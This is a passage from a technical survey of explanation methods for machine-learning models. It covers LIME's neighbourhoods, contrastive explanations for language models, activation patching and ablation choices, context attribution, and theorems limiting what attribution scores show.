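Similar inputs can also get very different explanations. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, give the example of advising one person to raise their salary to get a loan and a nearly identical person to lower it. Their method, LINEX, creates several neighbourhoods for the same input, fits a linear model to each with a limit on the size of every coefficient, and sums the models to get the final explanation. If two neighbourhoods disagree about a feature's sign, their coefficients move to opposite limits and cancel out. If they agree, the final explanation uses the smaller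 of the two effects.

LINEX therefore leaves out features whose direction of effect is uncertain. This is sensible when someone will act on the explanation, but a feature can then score zero because its effect reverses near x, and a user might want to know about that reversal.

### Images and text

The image version of LIME has no bins. It divides the picture into superpixels, switches each one off with probability ½ and fills it with its own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that with a very wide kernel, the coefficient of superpixel j is

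βⱼ = 2(E[f | j is on] − E[f]) = E[f | j is on] − E[f | j is off].

The two forms are equal because each superpixel is on in half of the samples. The contrast is between pictures that contain this patch and pictures that have its average colour instead. Patches of nearly uniform colour almost match their replacement, so the blind spot of single references also affects them. The default weights use cosine distance instead and do not factorise, so the formula is only approximate at the default width.

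Garreau and Mardaoui also tested a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. When the shape covers k superpixels, each one gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, because it affects the output only if the other k − 1 are also on. With five superpixels, each coefficient is about 1/16 and the total is about 5/16, although removing the whole shape lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values would be 1/5 each and add up to 1.

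For text, LIME removes words at random, and by default it removes every occurrence of a word at once, according to its documentation. It scores only words that appear in the text, so it cannot attribute a prediction to a missing word.

### Sampling around the input

Many papers describe LIME differently, saying that it samples around x by adding normally distributed noise to it. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe it this way, as does *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021). LIME's code for tables has an option to sample this way, but it is off by default and has no effect unless the user also turns off binning. If both the option and binning are off, LIME centres its samples on the average of the data, not on x.

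Other software does sample around x. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports results for a version of LIME that uses 200 normally distributed samples and a kernel width of 0.1. The coefficients from this version represent a different comparison from those of the default version, which uses 5,000 samples and quartile bins, so results for one may not hold for the other.

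In a narrow neighbourhood around x, the coefficients approximate the model's slopes. For the feature with bin means of 2, 6, 9 and 7, this version would probably give a positive coefficient in the second bin, where the default gives zero.

Shrestha and colleagues combined this kind of sampling with a more flexible surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws samples from a ball around x and fits connected line segments instead of a single linear function. LEMON, an earlier method, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate. They measured the typical gap (root mean square error) between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's, on new samples from the neighbourhood. These are the results for a neural network trained on wine data with 13 features:

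| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

LEMON differs from LIME in its sampling, and HF-LIME differs from LEMON in the shape of its surrogate. Both changes help at most kernel widths. At LIME's default width, its surrogate is off by about 0.5 on a probability, so it approximates the model poorly even in the neighbourhood its own kernel defines.

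A smaller error does not always make an explanation more useful, though. The bank's model is flat around its applicant, whose risk stays at 45 if their income rises from $35,000 to $36,000 or their debt falls from 70% to 65%. A surrogate fitted in a small enough ball would have no error, but all its coefficients would be zero, so the applicant could not learn from them why the bank rejected them.

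### Other meanings of "near"

Someone who asks why they were rejected may care more about the border between rejection and approval than about inputs close to their own. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) therefore sample around that border in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. Their method searches in growing spheres around x until it finds an input with a different decision. It then draws samples evenly from a ball around that input and fits the surrogate to them.

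They tested it on the half-moons dataset, which has two classes in interlocking crescents, so the direction of the border changes from place to place. LIME drew similar lines for three points in different parts of the picture, following the overall division between the classes instead of the nearby border. Narrowing the kernel helped, but not enough. The table shows how accurately each surrogate reproduced the classifier's decisions close to the explained inputs (1 is perfect):

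| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a tuned, narrower kernel | Sampling at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the four real datasets, moving the samples to the border helped much more than changing the kernel width. Moving them also changes the foil to the nearest input with the other decision, much as Counterfactual SHAP does. But an applicant may not be able to cross the nearest border. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that a single border point may not be enough if the border runs past x in several directions, and that the right size for the ball is unclear.

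Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six methods by plotting the samples each one used for the same input and the same neural network. The neighbourhoods looked very different:

| Method | Inputs used to fit the surrogate |
|---|---|
| LIME (sampling around x) | Random points around x, weighted by distance |
| GSLS (the border method above) | Points around the nearest input with a different decision |
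| LEAP | Points around x after reducing the data to fewer dimensions |
| PALEX | Copies of x with some values taken from other cases, weighted by patterns they share with x |
| LORE | Inputs like x from both classes, bred by a genetic algorithm |
| Kernel SHAP | Composite inputs, weighted by how many features they keep |

They also show that LIME and Kernel SHAP gave conflicting explanations for one prediction from census data. They argue that a user has no way to choose between the two because researchers proposed methods before saying what question an explanation should answer. For example, a rejected customer and a regulator looking for discrimination may need different neighbourhoods.

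Newer methods define the neighbourhood in other ways. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, which are inputs altered to change the model's prediction. Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO measures how much accuracy drops for each case when each feature is left out of the model, then clusters cases with similar drops. It uses the average drops in a cluster to explain every case in it.

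Two cases can therefore be near each other in R-LOCO even if their feature values are far apart. In the switch example, R-LOCO separates inputs that use x₁ and x₂ from those that use x₃ and x₄. But the basic version ignores the direction of an effect. It cannot separate the two halves of a model that outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, since both features matter equally in each half. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences to fix this.

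### No best explanation for every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat all such methods as ways of approximating a complicated function with a simple one. An explanation is the simple model g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here ξ is a random change to x, the distribution Z defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how much f and g disagree. Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, fit this description and differ only in their neighbourhoods and losses. LIME fits only when its surrogate and the model take the same kind of input. The default version for tabular data uses a surrogate with binary inputs to explain a model with continuous inputs, so Han and colleagues do not count it as true function approximation.

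They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This follows because the explanation is itself one of the allowed simple models, so its error must reach d for some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

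For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and let the simple models be straight lines. The line 2x − 1 is accurate to within 0.01 between 0.9 and 1, but at x = −1 it gives −3 instead of 1, an error of 4. The smallest maximum error a straight line can have over the whole range is ½, so d = ½.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood can include inputs very far from the first. One method could still be best for all the neighbourhoods a particular user cares about. But the theorem does mean that asking for the best explanation makes little sense until someone has specified the neighbourhood.

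The same problem affects tests of explanations. Using a model of life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. The methods that did best in each test were those that use the same kind of change as the test. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set the features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when they added random noise.

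Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by checking whether their explanations of a linear model recover its weights. Methods that add noise to continuous features do, while those that switch features on and off return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The check is useful for anyone who wants to know how sensitive the model is, but the product is also a correct answer to a different question. If a linear model adds 0.2 points of risk for each percentage point of debt, an applicant with debt of 70% would lower their risk by the weight, 0.2 points, by paying off one percentage point. The product, 14 points, is how much higher their risk is than that of someone with no debt.

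## Contrasts in language models

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, whereas the bank's model returns a single number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Anyone explaining a model's next word therefore has to decide which of these outputs to explain, or which two to compare.

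### One next word rather than another

The language model GPT-2 predicts "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) point out that attribution methods usually give most of the credit to the last word before the prediction, in this case "from". That word explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". They proposed explaining the difference between the model's outputs for the predicted word and for a foil, such as "crying". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* had recently done the same for text classifiers, using other methods.

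This takes only a subtraction if the attribution method is linear in the model. Let f_t be the model's output for the predicted word and f_f its output for the foil. Then

φᵢ(f_t − f_f) = φᵢ(f_t) − φᵢ(f_f).

For occlusion, let x′ be the prompt with word i replaced. The word's score for the difference f_t − f_f is [f_t(x) − f_f(x)] − [f_t(x′) − f_f(x′)]. This equals [f_t(x) − f_t(x′)] − [f_f(x) − f_f(x′)], which is the word's score for f_t minus its score for f_f. The same identity holds for Shapley values, which average differences of this kind, as long as both outputs use the same references. It also holds for Integrated Gradients, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

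Here are some invented scores for the logits of three possible next words:

| Word in the prompt | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

"From" has the highest score for "barking" but supports all three words equally, so its score cancels in both contrasts. "Dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it did not predict "walking". Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2. The 1.5 for "stop" combines 1.0 in favour of "barking" with 0.5 against "walking", but the contrast score alone does not show how much comes from each.

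Some methods are not linear, such as the gradient norm, which adds up the absolute values of a gradient's entries. If the gradients for two words are (2, 0) and (0, 2), both norms are 2 and their difference is 0, but the norm of the gradients' difference, (2, −2), is 4. For such methods, we have to subtract one word's output from the other's before computing the score.

Subtracting one word's logit from another's also removes an arbitrary offset shared by all the logits. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in one logit need not change the model's behaviour. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and a method that divides up a single logit mostly divides up this offset.

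### Tests of output contrasts

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrasts identify the right evidence, using pairs of English sentences of which only one is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", the word that rules out "himself" is "Katherine", so an explanation of "herself" rather than "himself" should rank "Katherine" highly. They used 12 sets of such pairs and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The table gives the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant word, so a method that always ranked one first would get 1:

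| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrast | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one word at a time | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |

Contrasts helped every method, but only slightly, and some of the plain methods did no better than random scores. On sentences where GPT-2 favoured the ungrammatical word, neither the contrastive nor the plain methods were clearly better. This is unsurprising, since a model that makes a grammatical mistake may not have used the relevant word.

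In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 would predict. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With gradient × input, accuracy was 64.0% for plain explanations and 65.6% for contrastive ones. With erasure, it was 63.1% and 64.6%. Students called contrastive erasure explanations useful 64.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% for plain ones. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, contrastive explanations raised accuracy only from 48% to 52%, which is about chance.

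Later work found cases where the foil makes almost no difference. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared plain and contrastive explanations of text classifiers. With two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, the explanations correlated at over 0.99, presumably because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. The two kinds of explanation also hardly differed for a classifier that sorted short biographies into five medical occupations.

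Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that explained a biography's label. People marked four words on average when the question named a foil and eight when it didn't. In one surgeon's biography, they left out "medical degree" when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician, as Lipton's condition would predict. But the markings for plain and contrastive questions agreed with each other about as well as different people's markings for the same question did. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default, which counts against the stronger claim in Miller's review.

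### Probabilities hide the foil

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found a problem with subtracting probabilities instead of logits. They studied models that translate English speech into languages with grammatical gender, such as Italian, where "curious" becomes "curiosa" or "curioso" depending on the speaker's gender. They masked parts of the recording to find which sounds determined the gender of the translated word.

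Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.01. Masking one part of the recording makes the whole word harder to recognise and halves both probabilities. Masking another part removes a cue to the speaker's gender, which changes them to 0.70 and 0.15. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

| Masked part | Drop in "curiosa" | Difference of the two drops | Drop in "curiosa" as a share of both | Drop in logit difference |
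|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the whole word | 0.45 | 0.445 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue to gender | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 2.96 |

The difference of probabilities ranks the wrong part first because the foil's probability is so small that halving it barely affects the score. The result is nearly the same as a plain explanation of "curiosa". Conti and colleagues instead proposed the target's share of the sum of the two probabilities, p_t/(p_t + p_f). When each word is a single token, this share depends only on the difference between the logits, so subtracting logits avoids the problem too.

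For translation into French, maps from the difference of probabilities correlated at 0.93 with plain maps, and maps from the share at 0.33. Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring parts of each recording. When they deleted 2% using the difference of probabilities, the model produced either form of the word in under 20% of cases, so the deleted parts mattered for the word in general. When they deleted 20% using the share, the model still produced one of the forms in over 30% of cases. Deleting the top 5% changed over 70% of the remaining feminine forms to masculine, but the rate of change from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine may be the model's default, in which case no sound in the recording triggers it.

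### Explaining real mistakes

Most of these tests used short sentences and foils that the researchers supplied. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied output contrasts to the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on four common benchmarks. It explained the logit difference between the first wrong token and a better one by tracing that difference back through the network instead of changing the input.

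In one case, a prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. Contrasting the comma with "and" showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made this model less likely to choose the comma over "and", though it did have that effect in a model about seven times larger. In a check on 60 mistakes, masking the highest-scoring tokens, 1.7 on average, changed the model's choice every time.

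People could see the reason for the mistake from input scores alone in most of the cases from three benchmarks, but many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. These judgments depend on how people read the maps. Two annotators agreed on the type of mistake in only 39% to 58% of cases before they discussed the categories. Agreement later reached 83% on one benchmark.

Finding a foil was harder than computing the scores. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if replacing the wrong token with it led to a correct answer. They found usable pairs of wrong token and foil for 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. On two benchmarks, they excluded about two thirds of mistakes because no single token met this requirement. A mistake that develops over several steps of reasoning may have no single-token foil.

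The choice among several plausible foils mattered less than the "barking" example suggests. In 12 cases with three extra foils each, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. However, these foils were all alternatives to the same mistake, whereas "crying" and "walking" differ from "barking" in different ways.

### Contrasts between two prompts

Researchers also use contrasts to find which parts of a network produce an answer. Most language models are transformers, which are built from layers of attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLPs process each position separately. The numbers that one of these components outputs for a given prompt are called its activation.

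Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the original prompt.

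They measure the output as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", so the method combines a contrast between two inputs with one between two outputs. Writing LD for this logit difference, the normalised effect is

(LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_original − LD_altered).

Suppose the difference is 4 for the original prompt, −2 for the altered prompt and 1 after patching. The effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the gap between the prompts. The effect is 0 if patching leaves the difference unchanged and 1 if it restores the whole gap.

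The third run resembles a composite input, except that the parts which come from the other prompt are inside the network. It also has the same trouble with joint effects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with two components that feed a third. We can copy activations from the original run into the altered one to see what restores the answer, or copy them the other way to see what breaks it. The size of the change, as a share of the gap, is then:

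| | Copying from original to altered | Copying from altered to original |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| Both components are needed | 0 for each | 1 for each |

The two directions of patching are the first and last steps of the orders that a Shapley value averages. Patching in one direction can therefore overlook both components, just as occlusion overlooked the bank applicant's missed payments and debt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised network, in which patching any one of several redundant components changes a decision but removing any one of them does not.

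Some real networks have partly redundant attention heads. When researchers disable one, a backup head takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the disabled head's effect, leaving about 30% visible.

### Components that do the same work for both prompts

If a component has the same activation for both prompts, the patched run still gives −2 after the activation is copied. The effect is therefore (−2 + 2)/6 = 0, even if the model could not answer either prompt without that component. A feature whose value matches the reference scores zero for the same reason.

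Heimersheim and Nanda's example compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It does not find those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need them equally. The choice of altered prompt thus determines what the experiment can find, as they show for "The Colosseum is in":

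| Compared with | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | Which landmark the prompt names |
| The same prompt in Italian | Which language it uses |
| A version that asks for the country instead of the city | Which fact about the landmark it asks for |

They recommend small prompt changes to find out what each component does, and prompts that vary everything relevant to check that a proposed set of components is complete.

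### Zeros, averages and other prompts

Ablation replaces a component's activation to see what the model does without that component. There are three common kinds. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampled ablation takes it from another prompt. Activation patching from an altered prompt into the original one is a form of resampled ablation.

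An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a task has two equally common kinds of prompt, and we are explaining one of the first kind. Each of three components adds some amount to the logit difference:

| | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation for the first and second kinds | 10 and 10 | 6 and −6 | 6 and −6 |
| Amount added for activation a | a/2 | a/2 | a²/12 |
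| Drop under zero ablation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Drop under mean ablation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Drop when resampled from the second kind | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Component A always adds 5. Zero ablation counts this contribution as important, while mean ablation and resampling treat it as background because it does not vary. Component C adds 3 for every prompt, so resampling finds no effect. Its average activation is 0, a value it never has for any real prompt, so mean ablation measures the effect of an artificial state. The results differ because each method compares the model with a different alternative, and none of them is wrong.

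*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the rest of the network compute as if the prompt were different, or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Resampling component B causes a drop of 6 because the replacement pushes the output towards the opposite answer, whereas a replacement that carried no information would cause a drop of only 3.

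To limit spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ℓ(f(X, a), f(X))].

Here f(X, a) is the model's output for prompt X with the activation set to a, and ℓ measures how far this is from the normal output. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random value's expected damage is an average over the constants it might take. If ℓ is the squared error, the drops for components A, B and C become 0, 3 and 0.

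They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using a resampled activation and 33% as much as using the mean. Most of the damage under the older methods therefore came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from a carefully matched altered prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both the mean and resampling and 0.59 for zero.

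The best constant is a good choice for measuring how well the model could do a task without a component's information. It is less suitable for explaining why the model answered "Paris" for one prompt and "Rome" for another, because it averages over the whole task and doesn't use the second prompt.

The results also depend on how researchers alter the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name for a similar one with adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping names. In the task with John and Mary, the two methods identified different sets of heads. Noise made a head that helps to detect repeated names look harmful, probably because it disrupted the head's normal behaviour. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names, which keeps the prompt realistic,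 and measuring logit differences, since probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer.

Recent papers do not agree on one replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean values. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit (a set of components and connections proposed to explain a behaviour) only in combination with a replacement rule. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave the replacement value, the output measure and the reference distribution unstated.

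Different contrasts can also produce different circuits without revealing different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were, and used a method that tests connections one by one and removes those that have little effect when patched. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When two connections can do the same work, the method has to keep one of them, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps.

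### Removing passages from the context

People who use a chatbot to summarise a document or answer questions from search results often want to know which passages its answer came from. Unlike most models, a language model can run on a shorter input, so we can delete a passage without replacing it. We then compare the original answer with what the model would do if it had never received that passage.

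We first have to decide which text may receive credit. A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own earlier tokens as input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used Integrated Gradients to explain answers to 120 questions and found that the model's earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Such scores explain only the next token, given everything already written, so a low score for a source document doesn't show that the document had little to do with a false statement in its summary. To learn what the document contributed, we have to keep the generated text fixed and divide the credit among the document's words alone.

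ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores each sentence in the context by its effect on the response. It removes random groups of sentences, records how probable the original response remains, and fits a sparse linear surrogate whose coefficients are the scores. Nguyen mentions CAGE, a 2025 method whose paper argues that existing context attributions are incomplete because they ignore how earlier parts of a response influence later ones.

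Deleting passages in groups matters because search results often repeat each other. If two passages both contain the answer, deleting one at a time, which is a form of occlusion, gives each a score of 0 because the other still supplies the answer. Both would also score 0 if the model could produce the answer from its training alone. Deleting one passage at a time therefore cannot distinguish an answer with two sources in the context from an answer with none.

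Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, measured how serious this problem is. Each question came with about 11 pieces of text, including passages from Wikipedia and generated sub-questions. They removed groups of these pieces, let the model answer again, and recorded how much the answer changed and whether it became less accurate. They then checked how well each method predicted the effect of removing a group:

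| Method | Correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| Removing one piece at a time | 0.24 |
| Shapley values, smaller sample | 0.56 |
| Shapley values, larger sample | 0.57 |
| Knot | 0.73 |

Knot is Tong and colleagues' own method, a separate model trained on the results of many such removals. It can divide credit among overlapping pieces, and it scores new passages without running the question-answering model again. Its advantage comes partly from this training, since the test used the same kind of removals. A Knot score predicts what a comparison would show, so anyone who needs to know whether an answer depended on a particular passage still has to remove the passage and check.

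Another difference is that ContextCite measures how probable the original response remains after a deletion, whereas Tong and colleagues let the model write a new answer. If the model reaches the same conclusion in different words, ContextCite's measure can fall sharply while Tong and colleagues' barely changes. ContextCite's measure therefore suits a reader who wants to know where a particular sentence came from, while Tong and colleagues' is more useful for finding out whether the answer would have been different.

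## What an attribution does and does not tell you

An attribution score measures how much of the difference in a given output a feature accounts for, compared with a particular set of references filled in a particular way.

For the bank's applicant, the sentence would be: "Missed payments account for 15 of the 40 points of extra risk compared with an applicant who earns $55,000, has no missed payments and has debt of 20%, when that applicant's values replace those of removed features." The words "account for" also depend on a rule for dividing credit, here the Shapley value. LIME explanations need different wording because LIME's coefficients don't divide up a total.

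The sentence describes the model's outputs for a particular set of inputs. It does not establish what would happen if the applicant changed something, or whether missed payments cause people to default. Sarpong and Commey list three stronger claims from applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, and that it matters more outside the model than another feature does. They conclude that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions.

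### Direction and size

A feature can have a positive score even when raising it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 2 − E[(X − 1)²] = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, so the feature's Shapley score is 2. This person's value is above average and its score is positive, but f is at its maximum at x = 1, and raising x to 2 would reduce the output to 1.

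The score is correct, because this person's output is 2 points above average. But it compares the output at x with outputs elsewhere on the curve, and advice about raising x requires the slope at x.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, calculated how often the score and the slope have opposite signs in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the explained input is x = 1. If the average of Xⁿ over the references is between ½ and 1, the signs differ in 25% to 50% of the models. For example, if n = 2 and the references are −0.87 and 0.87, equally likely, the score is about 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. With a = 2, the score is −0.5 but the slope is 3. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of the models.

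The scores also don't show which changes would improve the outcome, even when the reference has a better one. The bank's applicant has a score of 15 for missed payments, but clearing those payments alone would not lower their risk.

The size of a score is also easy to misread. In a linear model with independent features, the score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), so a large score means a large coefficient, an unusual value or both. Kumar and colleagues show that for a product of d independent features that each average zero, f(x) = x₁x₂…x_d, every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d, even if their values differ. The expected output is zero if any feature is missing, so it changes to f(x) only when the last feature is added, and each feature is last in 1/d of the possible orders.

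At the input (10, 0.1, 1), the output is 1 and each feature scores ⅓. Raising the first feature by 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.01, while raising the second by 0.1 doubles it to 2. Equal scores divide the credit reasonably, since no feature changes the average output without the others. They do not show which feature has the most extreme value or which one the output is most sensitive to.

### Zero scores, necessity and sufficiency

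Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. But a score can also be zero because the input matches the reference or because positive and negative effects cancel. For example, under the model f(x) = x, someone with an average value of x gets a score of zero, although any change in x changes their output. Showing that a model does not use a feature requires varying that feature across many inputs and finding no change. A nonzero score does not prove that the model uses the feature, because conditional scores can be nonzero for features it never uses.

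Another common reading is that a feature with a high score was necessary for the outcome, or sufficient for it. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, define both as shares of cases near the explained one:

- **Sufficiency:** among cases with a different value of the feature and a different decision, the share that get the explained case's decision once we give them its value.
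- **Necessity:** among cases with the same value and the same decision, the share whose decision changes once we change the value.

We can apply these definitions to missed payments as a reason for the bank's rejection. Suppose that all four combinations of missed payments and high debt are equally common, and count every applicant as near. The Shapley scores use the reference applicant with neither fault:

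| Bank's rule | Shapley score of missed payments | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fault leads to rejection | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Only both faults together lead to rejection | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Under the first rule, missed payments always lead to rejection, but removing them helps only people with low debt. Under the second, removing them always helps, but adding them leads to rejection only for people with high debt. The Shapley score is the same under both rules.

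Pawar and colleagues explain why SHAP mixes necessity and sufficiency. Changing one feature tests whether it was necessary when nearly all the other features keep their values from the explained input, and whether it is sufficient when nearly all the others come from the references. A Shapley score averages these tests with all the cases in between. Pawar and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Kommiya Mothilal and others, which found that the features explanation methods ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. It is therefore better to measure necessity or sufficiency directly, which takes the same kind of model runs.

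### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, scores like SHAP's give no guarantee about how the model behaves near the explained input. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a short distance δ from its current value and the others stay fixed. The user chooses between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", using only the attribution scores.

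The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is a random reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The first assumption is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that some of the references lie outside the short interval the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model can behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the interval and follow a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of ordinary size meet the second assumption.

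An invented example with one feature shows how the proof works. The explained input is 0, the reference is 2, and the user asks about values between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, each model's output changes linearly to its value at the reference.

| Model | Output between −1 and 1 | Output at the reference | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | −3 | 3 |
| Falling | −x | −3 | 3 |
| Flat | 0 | −3 | 3 |

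All three models get a score of 3, so the user cannot tell from the score which one they have. If the models output 3 at the reference instead, all three would get a score of −3, with no change near the explained input. The general proof extends this method to models with many features by using functions that depend on only one feature, so that this feature receives the whole difference.

"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Let sensitivity be the user's lowest chance of answering "falls" across all the models that fall, and let specificity be their lowest chance of answering "rises" across all the models that rise. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no way of using the scores can do better:

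specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

This result concerns the worst models in the class, so a rule of thumb could work for 99% of the networks that people actually train and still fail the test because of the remaining 1%. The theorem also does not prove that no method can have a certain set of desirable properties, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. SHAP has those properties, and the problem comes from using its scores to infer local behaviour.

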